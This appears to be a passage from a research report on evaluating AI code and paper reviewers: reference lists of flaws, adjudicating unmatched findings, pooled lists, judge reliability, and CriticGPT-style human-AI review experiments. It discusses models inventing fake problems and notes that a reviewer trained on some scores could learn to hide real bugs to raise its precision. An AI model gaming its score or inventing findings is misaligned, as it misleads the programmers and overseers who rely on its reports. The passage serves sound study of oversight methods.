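| Policy | Precision of A | Precision of B | Recall of A | Recall of B | F1 of A | F1 of B |
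|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as false | 3/4 = 0.75 | 4/10 = 0.40 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Leave out | 3/4 = 0.75 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Credit | 3/4 = 0.75 | 8/10 = 0.80 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Add to the list | 3/4 = 0.75 | 8/10 = 0.80 | 3/9 = 0.33 | 8/9 = 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.84 |

A's precision never changes, because its only unmatched finding is false. B's precision can double, and its F1 is higher than A's under every policy except the one that counts unmatched findings as false.

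Counting real flaws that the list lacks as false requires no further judgement. This is reasonable if the list is nearly complete, as Son and colleagues believed theirs was. Otherwise it penalises overseers for noticing more than the experimenters did. B could raise its precision from 0.40 to 0.67 by omitting the four real bugs that the list lacks, and a model trained on such a score might learn to omit such bugs.

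If real but unlisted flaws are left out of the precision calculation, a critique is neither penalized nor rewarded for finding them. Someone still has to identify the false findings, because leaving out every unmatched finding would give both protocols a precision of 1. *CoCoReviewBench* (Deng, Ke and colleagues, 2026) leaves out whole categories instead. Its references are human reviews of 3,900 machine-learning papers, and these reviews often cover only some of the important issues. It scores AI reviewers separately on each category of issue and skips a category if the human reviews lack it. This avoids the largest gaps, but human reviewers who commented on a paper's experiments may still have missed some of the problems with them.

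Crediting the real flaws makes precision the share of findings that are true, which is probably what most readers take it to mean. But recall still covers only the original five flaws, so missing the other four does not lower A's recall. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, points out that a review system can raise its precision by discarding doubtful findings, which also removes the real flaws among them from the report. If B discarded its two false findings and two of its four unlisted bugs, its precision would rise from 0.80 to 1.00 and its recall would stay at 0.80, although the programmer would hear about two fewer bugs.

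Adding the flaws to the list closes that gap. A's recall falls from 0.60 to 0.33 even though its critique is the same, because the longer list includes more flaws that A missed. The new figure is more accurate, but it isn't comparable with scores against the original list.

### Confirmed, plausible and fabricated comments

Kumar combines several of these policies in SWE-PRBench, which tests AI reviewers on 350 code changes from open-source projects. The reference list for each change consists of comments that human reviewers made at the time. A judge model gives each AI-written comment one of three labels:

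- confirmed, if it raises the same underlying issue as a human comment, in the same area of the code, and calls for the same type of change
- plausible, if it is a correct observation about the visible code that no human reviewer made
- fabricated, if it makes a false claim or refers to code that was not in the material provided

Plausible comments do not count as fabrications, but the overall score falls if they make up more than 70% of the total. This discourages reviewers from burying a few important comments under many minor ones. Protocol B would have four confirmed comments, four plausible and two fabricated, so it would avoid this penalty.

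Kumar tested eight models on 100 of the changes. Given little more than the changed lines, the models found between 21% and 31% of the issues that people had raised. The share of fabricated comments, averaged over three amounts of context, ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 42% for Llama 3.3 70B. Those two models had almost the same recall, about 22%, so recall alone would not show how much less a programmer could trust Llama's comments.

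However, a comment labeled "plausible" may be only a nitpick, a true finding too minor to be worth the reader's time, such as a remark that a variable has an unhelpful name. The number of plausible comments therefore probably overstates the number of unlisted flaws worth fixing. The labels are also somewhat uncertain. Labels assigned independently under the same rules matched the judge's on 83% of 30 comments (kappa 0.75), and a second judge model's labels matched the first's on 79% of 127 comments (kappa 0.62).

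### Pooled lists

Experimenters make a pooled list by combining every protocol's valid findings. Scoring against this list is equally fair to all the protocols that contributed to it, but it can be very unfair to one that comes later.

Suppose protocol C gives a person a different AI critic and also produces ten findings. Four match R1 to R4, four describe real bugs that neither A nor B reported, and two are false. C has found as many real bugs as B, with the same number of false findings. But if the experimenters score C against the nine-entry list without checking its unmatched findings, its precision is 0.40 and its recall 0.44, compared with 0.80 and 0.89 for B.

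| Reference list | Entries | Recall of A | Recall of B | Recall of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| With B's four bugs | 9 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| With B's and C's bugs | 13 | 0.23 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The remedy is to adjudicate C's findings as carefully as B's, extend the list again and rescore all three protocols. This makes the comparison fair, but it changes every published recall figure each time someone tests a new protocol. Freezing the list after the first round gives the protocols tested in that round a lasting advantage.

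*PRISM* (Phan, Huynh et al., 2026) pooled findings from the start because nobody can observe the true number of flaws in a scientific paper. It collected the human reviews of 1,000 papers submitted to machine-learning conferences and had five AI systems review the same papers. A model split the reviews into separate flaws and merged duplicates. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then read each paper and rejected the flaws it judged invalid. It rated the rest, which became the reference list, as critical if fixing them would take new experiments, a revised proof or a change to the main claims, and as minor if editing would be enough.

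The AI system Reviewer2 found 59% of the critical flaws on the pooled lists, compared with 34% for human reviewers. The other four AI systems found between 22% and 33%. The lists include only flaws that at least one of these human or AI reviewers found, so true recall may be lower for all of them.

The ranking also depends on the judge. Wrongly accepting a finding into a pooled list raises its author's precision and recall and lowers everyone else's recall, so an overseer with many findings has the most to gain from a lenient judge. If the judge accepted B's two false findings, the list from A and B would grow to eleven entries. B's recall would rise from 0.89 to 0.91 and its precision from 0.80 to 1.00, while A's recall would fall from 0.33 to 0.27.

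The judge rejected about 3% of Reviewer2's flaws and 19% of those from another system, CycleReviewer. Apparently none of the rejected flaws was rated critical, but this may be because the judge was told to rate severity only for valid flaws. Phan and colleagues tried a second judge model on some of the data and left validating the judge against human judgements to future work. For now, Reviewer2's lead over human reviewers depends largely on the judgements of one lightweight model.

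### Bugs that maintainers fixed and bugs that agents found

PROBE shows how large the gap between unmatched and false can be. Paina and colleagues took a snapshot of 20 open-source projects from the start of 2025 and listed the bugs in it that the maintainers, the people who look after each project, fixed over the next 18 months. They built the list in six steps:

1. From 13,254 recorded code changes, fixed rules and a model picked out 4,296 that repaired bugs.
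2. A model extracted 4,763 candidate bugs from those changes, separating bugs with different root causes.
3. The team traced each candidate back to the snapshot and dropped those whose code did not exist there or had moved to another file, which left 3,345.
4. A coding agent checked whether each bug was already present in the snapshot, which left 2,501.
5. The agent wrote a report of each bug without mentioning the fix.
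6. A model merged duplicates, which left 2,457.

An audit suggested that roughly a tenth of the entries are wrong. An AI agent that reviewed the whole list rejected 209 of them (8.5%), for example because the bug appeared only after the snapshot. A person who labelled 100 entries without seeing the agent's verdicts rejected 12. But the two largely disagreed about which entries were wrong. The agent had rejected 17 of the same 100, and only six of those were among the person's 12 (kappa 0.29). Paina and colleagues therefore kept the whole list, so even a perfect overseer might fall well short of 100% recall.

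They then used AI agents, built on ten models, to search the projects for bugs. The best precision was 8.1%, so if every finding that matched no known bug were false, more than nine in ten of the agents' reports would have been wrong.

To find out, Paina and colleagues gave a panel of AI judges 100 findings from each of nine models. Leaving aside inconclusive cases, the panel judged 96% of the matched findings and 84% of the unmatched ones to be real bugs. About 7% of findings matched the list, so the overall share of real bugs should be

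0.07 × 0.96 + 0.93 × 0.84 ≈ 0.85

which agrees with the reported 85%. Counting unmatched findings as false thus gives a precision of about 7%, and crediting the real ones gives about 85%.

The choice of policy also changes the comparison between models. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash had similar precision against the list, at 6.9% and 6.4%. The panel judged 95% of GPT-5.4's findings real but only 73% of Gemini's. Both models' findings matched the list so rarely that the match rate was a poor indicator of how often either model was wrong.

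Precision against the list also varied by project, averaging 22.9% on pypdf, which has 165 listed bugs, and 0.6% on jose, a cryptography library with only three. An agent that reported a hundred real bugs in jose could match at most three entries.

Paina and colleagues estimated how much of the low precision comes from the list's 18-month limit. They modelled how quickly maintainers fix the bugs in a snapshot, measuring time in bug-fixing changes because the projects have busy and quiet months. As a check, they fitted three curves to the first half of each project's fixes. The curves predicted between 928 and 1,008 fixes in the second half; the actual number was 1,049. Fitted to the full period, the curves predict that maintainers will have fixed between 5,200 and 5,900 of the original bugs after five years, and between 7,200 and 9,400 after ten.

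A finder that reported exactly those bugs would have a precision of between 26% (2,457/9,400) and 47% (2,457/5,200). The agents' precision of 7% is well below that range, so most of their unmatched findings are not bugs that maintainers were about to fix. The estimates are of little use beyond ten years, because the three curves fit the observed period about equally well but give totals of about 13,000, 15,000 and 748,000 for the bugs that maintainers will eventually fix.

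### Can the adjudicator be fooled?

In adjudication, a judge decides whether a finding is true rather than whether it is on the list, and the judge can be wrong. Models write fluent, specific explanations even when they are mistaken, so a judge that reads the explanation without testing it may accept a false finding because it sounds right.

One defence is to require evidence that doesn't depend on the overseer's argument. PROBE's judges had to write a demonstration that triggered the bug in a running copy of the project. The demonstration had to reach the faulty code through something a real user would call, since almost any function will fail if given absurd input directly. The judges also had to describe a realistic situation in which the bug would occur, and reject findings that described intended behaviour. If a demonstration was impossible, for example because the bug depended on exact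 timing, a judge could confirm the bug by reasoning but had to report low confidence. Two models judged each finding, and two others took over if they disagreed. The whole check cost 86 cents per finding.

Critiques of papers can sometimes be checked by running code, though this is harder than for critiques of programs. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent papers and also gave twelve AI reviewers the unaltered versions. The unaltered papers could contain mistakes too, so an issue raised on one was not necessarily false. A model first picked out the clear claims of error, then chose a suitable check for each. Python calculations tested numerical claims, computer algebra software tested mathematical claims, and judge models compared claims about citations with the cited papers. Judge models could also label an issue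 ambiguous.

Most of the systems had false-positive rates below 10%, and claims about mathematics were the main source. The design has one conflict of interest, because the mathematical checks came from Skepthical, a reviewing system that Zubeldia and colleagues built and included among the twelve. If Skepthical makes a mistake when reviewing a paper, it may repeat the mistake when adjudicating.

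Another defence is to compare the judge's verdicts with a person's. One member of the PROBE team graded 180 findings without knowing which model had written them or what the panel had decided. The team member and the panel both reached a verdict on 131 findings, and agreed on 93% of those (kappa 0.77).

| Grader's verdict | Panel: real | Panel: not real | Panel: inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 103 | 0 | 0 |
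| Not real | 9 | 19 | 6 |
| Unsure | 35 | 5 | 3 |

That is good agreement, but all nine disagreements were findings that the panel accepted and the person rejected. The panel reached a verdict on 28 findings that the person considered false, and it accepted those nine, or about a third. Demonstrations evidently don't stop every false finding, perhaps because a program can behave as described without that being a bug.

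The person was also unsure about 43 findings, and the panel accepted 35 of them. The share of real bugs in this sample was between 57%, if none of the 43 was real, and 81%, if all of them were. The panel's 85% may therefore be too high, but even 57% is about eight times the agents' precision against the list.

Experimenters can also test an adjudicator by slipping in claims they know to be false. Kwon did this in a small study of AI code review, with fabricated claims about as hard to judge as the real findings. The adjudicator rejected all 12 fabricated claims and kept 11 of 12 real ones. With so few claims, the true rejection rate could be as low as 75%. The test is still a good idea because it directly measures how often the adjudicator accepts false claims, which is its most damaging error, and it doesn't require an expert to settle what is true.

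### Real flaws that nobody fixes

A finding can be true but have little value. About 7% of the agents' findings in PROBE matched bugs that maintainers fixed within 18 months. The estimated number of bugs fixed within ten years is roughly three to four times the number on the list, and the agents showed no detectable preference for bugs fixed early or late. If that pattern continues, between 21% and 27% of the findings will match bugs fixed within ten years. Since about 85% of the findings are real, more than two-thirds of the real ones would remain unfixed for at least a decade at the maintainers' current pace.

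This could mean that agents mostly report bugs that nobody cares about. Paina and colleagues argue that lack of time can't be the whole explanation, because unfixed bugs would then resemble fixed ones, and the agents' findings are of a different kind. Wrong arithmetic and comparisons made up 19% of what agents found and 10% of what maintainers fixed. Code that fails to handle a type of input it should support made up 8% of what agents found and 18% of what maintainers fixed. Maintainers also fixed more bugs that appear only on certain computers or that somebody has to notice on the screen.

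But maintainers can only fix bugs they know about. An unsupported input usually leads to an error message and a complaint, while a slightly wrong total may go unnoticed for years and could do more damage. Many of the agents' bugs are probably unimportant, but the low rate of fixes is only weak evidence of that.

A better test would be whether maintainers accept a bug report that comes with a ready-made fix. Paina and colleagues define a bug in almost these terms in one of their statistical models, but the panel judged whether a realistic user could trigger wrong behaviour. In the worked example, a similar test might show that the programmer would fix the overwritten reports at once and ignore B's other three unlisted bugs. If all four matched flaws are worth acting on, five of B's ten findings would then be both true and worth acting on, although its adjudicated precision would still be 0.80.

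### Estimating how many flaws remain unseen

Even a pooled list contains only flaws that somebody reported. Researchers can estimate how many flaws nobody reported from the overlap between the flaws that two reviewers found. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking the fish from one catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second.

Suppose one reviewer finds 12 real flaws, another finds 10, and six appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's flaws. If the second reviewer also found half of all the flaws, there must be about 20 of them:

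estimated total = (12 × 10) / 6 = 20

Together the reviewers found 16 different flaws, so about four remain unseen.

The calculation assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. In practice some flaws are obvious to everyone and others to almost no one. Suppose each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding each of a program's ten easy flaws and a 10% chance of finding each of its thirty hard ones. On average each reviewer finds 12 flaws, of which 8.4 are shared. The estimate is 12 × 12 / 8.4, or about 17, when the true number is 40. It is too low because the easy flaws create most of the overlap, which makes the reviewers look more thorough than they are.

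Protocols A and B have the same problem. A found three real flaws, and B found eight, including all three of A's. The estimated total is (3 × 8)/3 = 8, but nine flaws are already known, because R5 is on the list and neither protocol found it.

AI reviewers often miss the same flaws. Paina and colleagues compared repeated runs of GPT-5.6 Luna with runs of other models. The other models found a listed bug only 5% of the time when none of nine Luna runs had found it, and 87% of the time when all nine had. Adding a second AI model to a pool may therefore reveal fewer of the flaws missing from the list than its separate score would suggest.

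The repeated runs also show how far the overlap method can go wrong. An average run of Luna produced 2,636 distinct findings, 57% of which also appeared in another run. The formula then gives a total of about 4,600, but ten runs produced 7,472 different findings. Using all ten runs doesn't solve the problem if the calculation still assumes that every finding is equally likely to appear. It gives a total of 7,577, which would mean that the runs had found nearly everything. The same calculation predicts about 790 new findings in the last five runs, when in fact there were 1,783. (These totals include false findings, so they are not estimates of the number of real bugs.)

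Other errors push the estimate up. If the matcher overlooks two of the six shared flaws in the first example, the total rises from 20 to 30. False findings also raise it, because two reviewers seldom invent the same one. So do reviewers who look for different things, because they overlap less than chance would predict. An average Luna run found 7.6% of the flaws that the maintainers fixed. Comparing that run with the maintainers' fixes gives a total of about 35,000, more than seven times the estimate from two Luna runs on the same code.

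## What happened when people reviewed code with an AI critic

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues compared how well people, AI models, and people helped by a model found known bugs in AI-written programs. It was the first experiment to test assisted people on planted bugs. Saunders and colleagues had tested assistance on short summaries, while McAleese's team used real programming requests to ChatGPT.

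The critic, CriticGPT, was a GPT-4 model that the team trained to write critiques. It quoted passages from a program and commented on each. For example, one program was supposed to open only files inside a folder called /safedir, and it checked whether a file's path began with "/safedir". CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name, such as /safedir2, would also pass the check.

Newer models have long surpassed CriticGPT. Trębacz and colleagues, who built OpenAI's later code reviewer, wrote in 2025 that CriticGPT was meant for simpler tasks and unsuitable for practical use. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes models searching for previously unknown logic bugs, which rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The 2024 detection rates are therefore a poor guide to current models. The experiment is still worth studying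 for its design and for how people used the critiques.

### Planted bugs and bugs that people had already caught

For the planted set, contractors edited ChatGPT's programs to introduce subtle bugs, then described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. In the paper's example, a program has to create several separate lists. The contractor's edit makes it create one list and refer to it several times, so a change made through one reference shows up in all of them.

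Contractors also ran an AI critic on the altered program three times. If the critic caught the bug every time, they were supposed to plant a trickier one, although the team did not enforce this strictly. The rule made the bugs noticeably harder to find for both the critics and the researchers.

The rule mainly removes bugs that a critic almost always catches. If the critic catches a bug with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, it misses the bug at least once in three tries with probability 1 − p³. A bug that the critic catches half the time has an 88% chance of staying in the set. The chance falls to 27% for a bug it catches 90% of the time, and to 3% for one it catches 99% of the time.

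This rule puts models at a disadvantage against people because it removes bugs that are easy for a model to find but keeps bugs that are easy only for a person. The disadvantage was probably smaller for the final CriticGPT than for ChatGPT, since contractors had checked their bugs against ChatGPT and early versions of CriticGPT.

An earlier reviewer had given each program in the detected set a low score and pointed out a clear problem. These bugs were natural, but on average they were less severe than the planted ones and easier for people to find. Neither set is a fair sample of ChatGPT's mistakes, since contractors invented the planted bugs and the detected set leaves out whatever the earlier reviewers missed.

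The planted bugs also shaped the critic, because most of its training data contained them. Contractors ranked critiques of the altered programs, a reward model learned to predict their rankings, and the team then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. CriticGPT learned to omit many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. But critics trained only on unaltered programs did much worse on both sets in automated tests. The team suspected this was because contractors had disagreed too much about critiques of programs without a known bug.

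### How contractors rated the critiques

Contractors saw four critiques of the same program side by side, without knowing who or what had written them, along with a description of the known bug. Nobody rated their own critiques in the evaluation. The form had six questions, each with a scale from 1 to 7:

- Did the critique point out the known bug?
- Did it miss any clear and severe problems?
- Did it contain at least one nitpick?
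- Did it contain at least one fake problem?
- How concise was it?
- How good was it compared with the other three?

On the first four questions, a rating of 4 meant the contractor was unsure. The team compared ratings within each group of four. If one critique scored 2 for comprehensiveness and another scored 1, the first counted as more comprehensive, even though both scores were low. People rate more consistently within a group than across different programs.

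Contractors agreed with one another most often about whether a critique included the known bug. This is comparatively easy to judge, because the rater only has to compare the critique with a description of the bug. To judge whether a critique missed a severe problem, the rater has to know what else is wrong with the program. Raters can also reasonably disagree about what counts as a nitpick.

Knowing about a bug also seemed to help contractors judge which critique was better overall. They often disagreed about this when the program was an ordinary low-rated answer from ChatGPT, but agreed much more when it contained a planted bug and they had a description of it. A reference list can therefore be useful even to experimenters who want an overall judgement of quality.

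### Nitpicks and invented problems

The form has separate questions for nitpicks and fake problems because they do different kinds of harm. Nitpicks waste the reader's time, but a programmer who acts on one usually does little damage. A fake problem takes longer to deal with because somebody has to work out that it is false, and a programmer who believes it may break working code. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that people rating ChatGPT's answers sometimes made mistakes after seeing problems the critic had invented.

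A single precision score can hide this difference. Suppose again that the programmer would fix only one of protocol B's four unlisted bugs. B then has five useful findings, three nitpicks and two invented problems. If precision counts only useful findings, it is 0.50, the same as if the other five were all invented. But the programmer could skim past three nitpicks much faster than disprove three more invented problems.

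The form is limited because it asks only whether a critique contains at least one error of each kind. Protocol A has one false finding out of four and B has two out of ten, so both would get a "yes" for fake problems, although B has the lower share. Longer critiques also look worse on this question even if their findings are equally reliable. If each finding independently has a 10% chance of being invented, a critique with four findings has a 34% chance of containing at least one invented finding, and a critique with ten has a 65% chance. McAleese and colleagues accordingly describe their measures as analogous to precision and recall.

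Models asked for a verdict on code can report far more invented problems than nitpicks. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models whether programs met their requirements, then sorted 4,190 explanations the models gave for rejecting correct programs. In about 48% of these, the model claimed that the program's logic was wrong. In another 14% it relied on requirements that nobody had stated, in 13% it reported errors at boundaries that the program handled, and in 12% it misread the requirements. Complaints about speed or style were rare, but they may be more common in critiques, where a model has to list problems rather than decide whether a program is correct.

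### Results for people, models and teams

ChatGPT and CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques of these programs to human-written ones more than 80% of the time.

The preference was weaker on bugs that people had already caught.

| Comparison on the detected set | How often raters preferred the first | Range |
|---|---|---|
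| CriticGPT against a person alone | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| Person with CriticGPT against a person alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |

The ranges are 69% confidence intervals, about half as wide as the usual 95% intervals, but all three results are still clearly above 50%. The results don't show whether raters preferred CriticGPT alone to a person with CriticGPT, because the first two rows compare each with a person alone and their ranges overlap.

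McAleese and colleagues read some of the human critiques to find out why the contractors had done worse. The main reason was that contractors working alone made fewer comments. They also sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge, for example of a particular Python library, and some of the bugs were hard. The contractors were typical of the people who reviewed ChatGPT's code, and the team thought some other people could surely beat the models.

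Contractors working with CriticGPT started from its critique and could keep, edit or delete each comment and add new ones. They often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, but less often edited them or added their own. The resulting critiques were more comprehensive than those of people working alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's. Nitpicks and invented problems were both most common in ChatGPT's critiques, followed by CriticGPT's, then those of contractors working with CriticGPT, and finally those of people working alone.

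The contractors' editing probably explains much of this. They could make a critique more accurate by deleting false comments, but they had to write a new comment to report a bug the model missed. In the worked example, the person in protocol B could delete both false findings and still miss R5.

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* suggests why people add so little. In the study, 29 developers reviewed programs, some after receiving a review by GPT-4. Those who received one mostly commented on the places it had flagged, and they kept an average of 89% of its findings. Across 24 reviews in each condition, they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for developers working alone.

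Developers found a median of half the planted problems whether or not they had GPT-4's review, which identified an average of only 42%. The review could therefore add little to what they found, whereas CriticGPT caught far more planted bugs than the contractors did. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* suggests showing people the automated review only after they have submitted their own comments, so that it can't direct their attention.

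McAleese and colleagues also tried CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that one reviewer had rated "flawless", most of which were not about code. If CriticGPT reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second reviewer agreed that the critique had identified a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When people re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. Selection may explain part of the difference, because CriticGPT determined which answers got a second review as well as showing the reviewer what to look for.

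### Trading length against accuracy

The more claims a critique contained, the more likely it was to include the known bug, and the more likely it was to include a nitpick or an invented problem. The team controlled this trade-off with a search method called Force Sampling Beam Search. It works as follows:

1. Make CriticGPT start by quoting a passage from the program, and generate four possible critiques.
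2. Score the critiques with the reward model and keep the best two.
3. Make CriticGPT extend each of those two by quoting another passage, generating four versions of each.
4. Repeat the scoring and extending until there have been four rounds, which produce 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques.
5. Choose the critique, from any round, with the highest value of

reward model's score + bonus × number of quoted passages

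The bonus determines how much quality the search gives up for a longer critique. Here is an example with three candidates and made-up scores.

| Candidate | Reward model's score | Total, bonus 0.3 | Total, bonus 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 quoted passages | 3.0 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| 4 quoted passages | 2.6 | 3.8 | 5.8 |
| 6 quoted passages | 1.4 | 3.2 | 6.2 |

With no bonus, the search chooses the critique with two passages. With a bonus of 0.3 it chooses the one with four, and with a bonus of 0.8 it chooses the one with six. Since the candidates and their scores stay the same, the team could change the length of the critiques without retraining CriticGPT.

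The team tested four bonus sizes, which produced critiques averaging about two, three, four and five quoted passages. For each size, they measured how often critiques were comprehensive and how often they contained spurious claims (nitpicks or invented problems). Plotting one rate against the other gives a curve on which larger bonuses make critiques more comprehensive but less accurate. CriticGPT's standard setting averaged about four passages.

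People working with CriticGPT did better than this curve. Their critiques were more comprehensive than a model's critiques with the same rate of spurious claims. They must have been able to tell, at least some of the time, which comments were worth keeping, because deleting comments at random would have removed comments about real bugs along with false ones, much as a smaller bonus does.

A person may not always improve a critique. The curve describes models from 2024 with a search over 28 critiques. Without a person's help, a better critic, or a second model that checks each comment, might do as well as the human-AI team. The result also comes from the detected set, whose bugs were easier for people to find, so people may also have found it easier to recognise correct comments about them.

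The curve also doesn't show which bonus is best. CriticGPT was meant to help people rate ChatGPT's answers more accurately, so that OpenAI could train better models on those ratings. To find the best bonus, the team would have had to collect a set of ratings with each one, train a model on each set, and compare the models. That was too expensive, so they assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better training. They acknowledged that critics might also introduce new biases into the ratings, and that consistent biases could make training worse.

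The programs were also short, usually with a bug that a critic could point to in one place. McAleese and colleagues did not test programs with several files or bugs spread across many lines. They also thought CriticGPT's rate of nitpicks and invented problems was still quite high.

### Finding bugs and choosing the right program

In another experiment, the team tested whether critiques helped people make correct decisions. They generated many solutions to difficult competition-style programming problems, then paired solutions that passed all the tests with solutions that failed. Contractors saw both programs and an AI critique of each, and had 20 minutes to decide which program was correct without running the code.

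The critiques did not help significantly. McAleese and colleagues suspected the critic was at a disadvantage because they had sampled many solutions to find the pairs but only one critique of each program. The critic often failed to spot the bugs in the incorrect solutions. It was also an early version, without the search method, so the result is weak evidence of what a stronger critic could do.

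Even a critic that finds most bugs may not help people choose correctly, because it may invent equally convincing bugs in correct programs. Suppose that a critique reports a serious bug in the incorrect program with probability r and in the correct program with probability f. A person who can't check the claims picks whichever program has no reported bug, and guesses if both have one or neither does. The probability of choosing correctly is then

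1/2 + (r − f)/2

| Critic | r | f | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.40 | 0.10 | 65% |
| Aggressive | 0.80 | 0.60 | 60% |

The aggressive critic reports bugs in twice as many incorrect programs but leads to slightly worse decisions. A test made up only of programs with known bugs would not show this, because it doesn't measure f. It would also give no credit for reporting an invented bug in an incorrect program, even though that report would lead the person to the right choice.

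Jin and Chen observed a shift of this kind in GPT-4o. They tested it on correct and faulty versions of 164 short programs. When GPT-4o had to answer only yes or no, it rejected 43 of the correct programs and accepted four of the faulty ones. When it also had to explain any problem and fix it, it accepted none of the faulty programs but rejected 120 of the correct ones. Its accuracy fell from 86% to 63%. The other models changed less. For example, the share of correct programs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected rose from about 26% to 36%.

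A model can also miss that a program is faulty even when another model can describe the fault. McAleese and colleagues trained models to predict whether a program contained a planted bug, without having to name the bug. In the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time.

Critiques have since helped some AI judges with competition problems. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a weaker model judged whether a stronger model's solution was correct. In one condition, the judge saw the solution and the stronger model's arguments for it. In another, it also saw arguments from a critic that could agree or disagree with the solution. The score was the average of two F1 scores, one for identifying correct solutions and one for identifying incorrect ones.

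Elasky and colleagues tested three pairs of models on code. The critic raised one pair's score by 14 percentage points, or 7 with a simpler prompt, and made no significant difference to the other two. It also helped both pairs that worked on visual logic puzzles. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement rather than from further argument.

Elasky and colleagues concluded that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checks the critic's claims for itself. In the correct verdicts the team examined, gpt-oss-20B, one of the judges that didn't benefit, did its own checking 67–82% of the time without a critic but only 16–31% of the time with one. Both conditions held for the three pairs that benefited and neither held for the two that didn't, so the experiment can't show how much each condition matters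 separately.

The contractors in the 2024 competition test probably lacked both advantages, because the critic often missed the bugs and they couldn't run the programs to check its critiques. In the main experiment, they could run code and usually took much longer.

There is less evidence that assistance improves people's decisions when they could ask a good model instead. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of human judges in which the forms of assistance tested gave no overall advantage. The researchers knew of no public experiment in which people using a more elaborate protocol did better than people who just consulted a modern model that was free to argue for its own answer.

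A more direct way to test a critique is to see what happens when somebody acts on it. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has a model revise its programs for competition problems when given a critique, and measures how often incorrect programs become correct and correct ones become incorrect. A false finding doesn't affect the score if the model doesn't act on it, but it counts against the critic if it leads the model to break a working program.

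## How the weight given to misses and false findings decides the ranking

If one protocol is at least as good as another on both precision and recall, and better on one of them, experimenters can rank it first without deciding how much a missed flaw matters. F-beta rises whenever precision or recall does, so the order is the same for every beta. Paina and colleagues found such a case among the bug-finding agents in PROBE. GPT-5.6 Luna at its highest reasoning effort had higher recall (17.3% against 16.9%) and precision (7.1% against 6.7%) than GPT-5.6 Sol at medium effort, and it cost $131 to run, compared with $678 for Sol.

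Protocol B beats A in the same way if its four unlisted bugs count as correct. But against the original list, B has higher recall and A has higher precision, so their ranking depends on how much weight misses and false findings get. These weights can matter a great deal for real products. Pereira and colleagues found that 78.0% of Gemini Code Assist's comments were useful, but that it detected only 8.1% of the known bugs. That might suit a team that hates wasted comments, but it would alarm one that relies on the tool to catch bugs.

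### Choosing beta

F-beta has a simpler form in terms of the lengths of the reference list and the critique:

F-beta = (1 + b²)TP / (b² × number of reference flaws + number of findings)

| Score | Protocol A | Protocol B |
|---|---|---|
| F0.5 | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| F1.5 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| F2 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

The protocols tie when

3 / (5b² + 4) = 4 / (5b² + 10)

which gives b² = 2.8, or a beta of about 1.67. A study that reported F1.5 would therefore rank A first, and one that reported F2 would rank B first. Few people could explain why they had chosen one of those numbers over the other.

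Suppose each flaw found adds v to a critique's score and each false finding subtracts c. A's critique then scores 3v − c and B's scores 4v − 6c, so B wins only if v exceeds 5c. Both protocols found R1, R2 and R3, so the comparison depends on the value of finding R4. Finding R4 may justify five extra false findings if the flaw could crash the program, but probably doesn't if it only misaligns a column in the report.

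This calculation can disagree with F-beta even when the weights look the same. F2 gives a miss four times the weight of an unmatched finding, and it ranks B first. But if v is 4c, A's critique is worth 11c and B's only 10c. The rankings differ because F-beta depends on the weighted errors per flaw found. With a weight of four, A has 9 weighted errors over three matches, or 3 per match, and B has 10 over four, or 2.5 per match. The two methods disagree whenever the weight on a miss is between 2.8 and 5. An experimenter who can roughly estimate v and c should use them instead of F-beta.

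The choice of weight matters less than whether the unmatched findings are real flaws. If B's critique gets credit for its four unlisted flaws, it is worth 8v − 2c and beats A's whenever 5v exceeds c. That is true whenever A's critique is worth reading, because A's has a positive value only if 3v exceeds c. Adjudication therefore lowers the value of v above which B wins from five times the penalty for a false finding to a fifth of it.

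### When a finding is worth showing

These sums leave out the time it takes to check a finding that turns out to be right. Trębacz and colleagues include it in the rule they give for OpenAI's code reviewer, which aims for findings with a high value of

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

A finding is worth showing if the result is above zero. Writing S for the cost saved, V for the cost of checking and F for the cost of a false alarm, that means

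P(correct) > (V + F) / (S + F)

Suppose that catching a bug early saves an hour, checking a finding takes five minutes, and a false alarm does another ten minutes' worth of damage. The reviewer should then show any finding with more than a 15/70, or 21%, chance of being right. B's critique has six more findings than A's but only one more match with the original list, so by that list the extra findings are right 17% of the time, just below that threshold. After adjudication, B has five more correct findings than A, so the extra findings are right 83% of the time, well above it.

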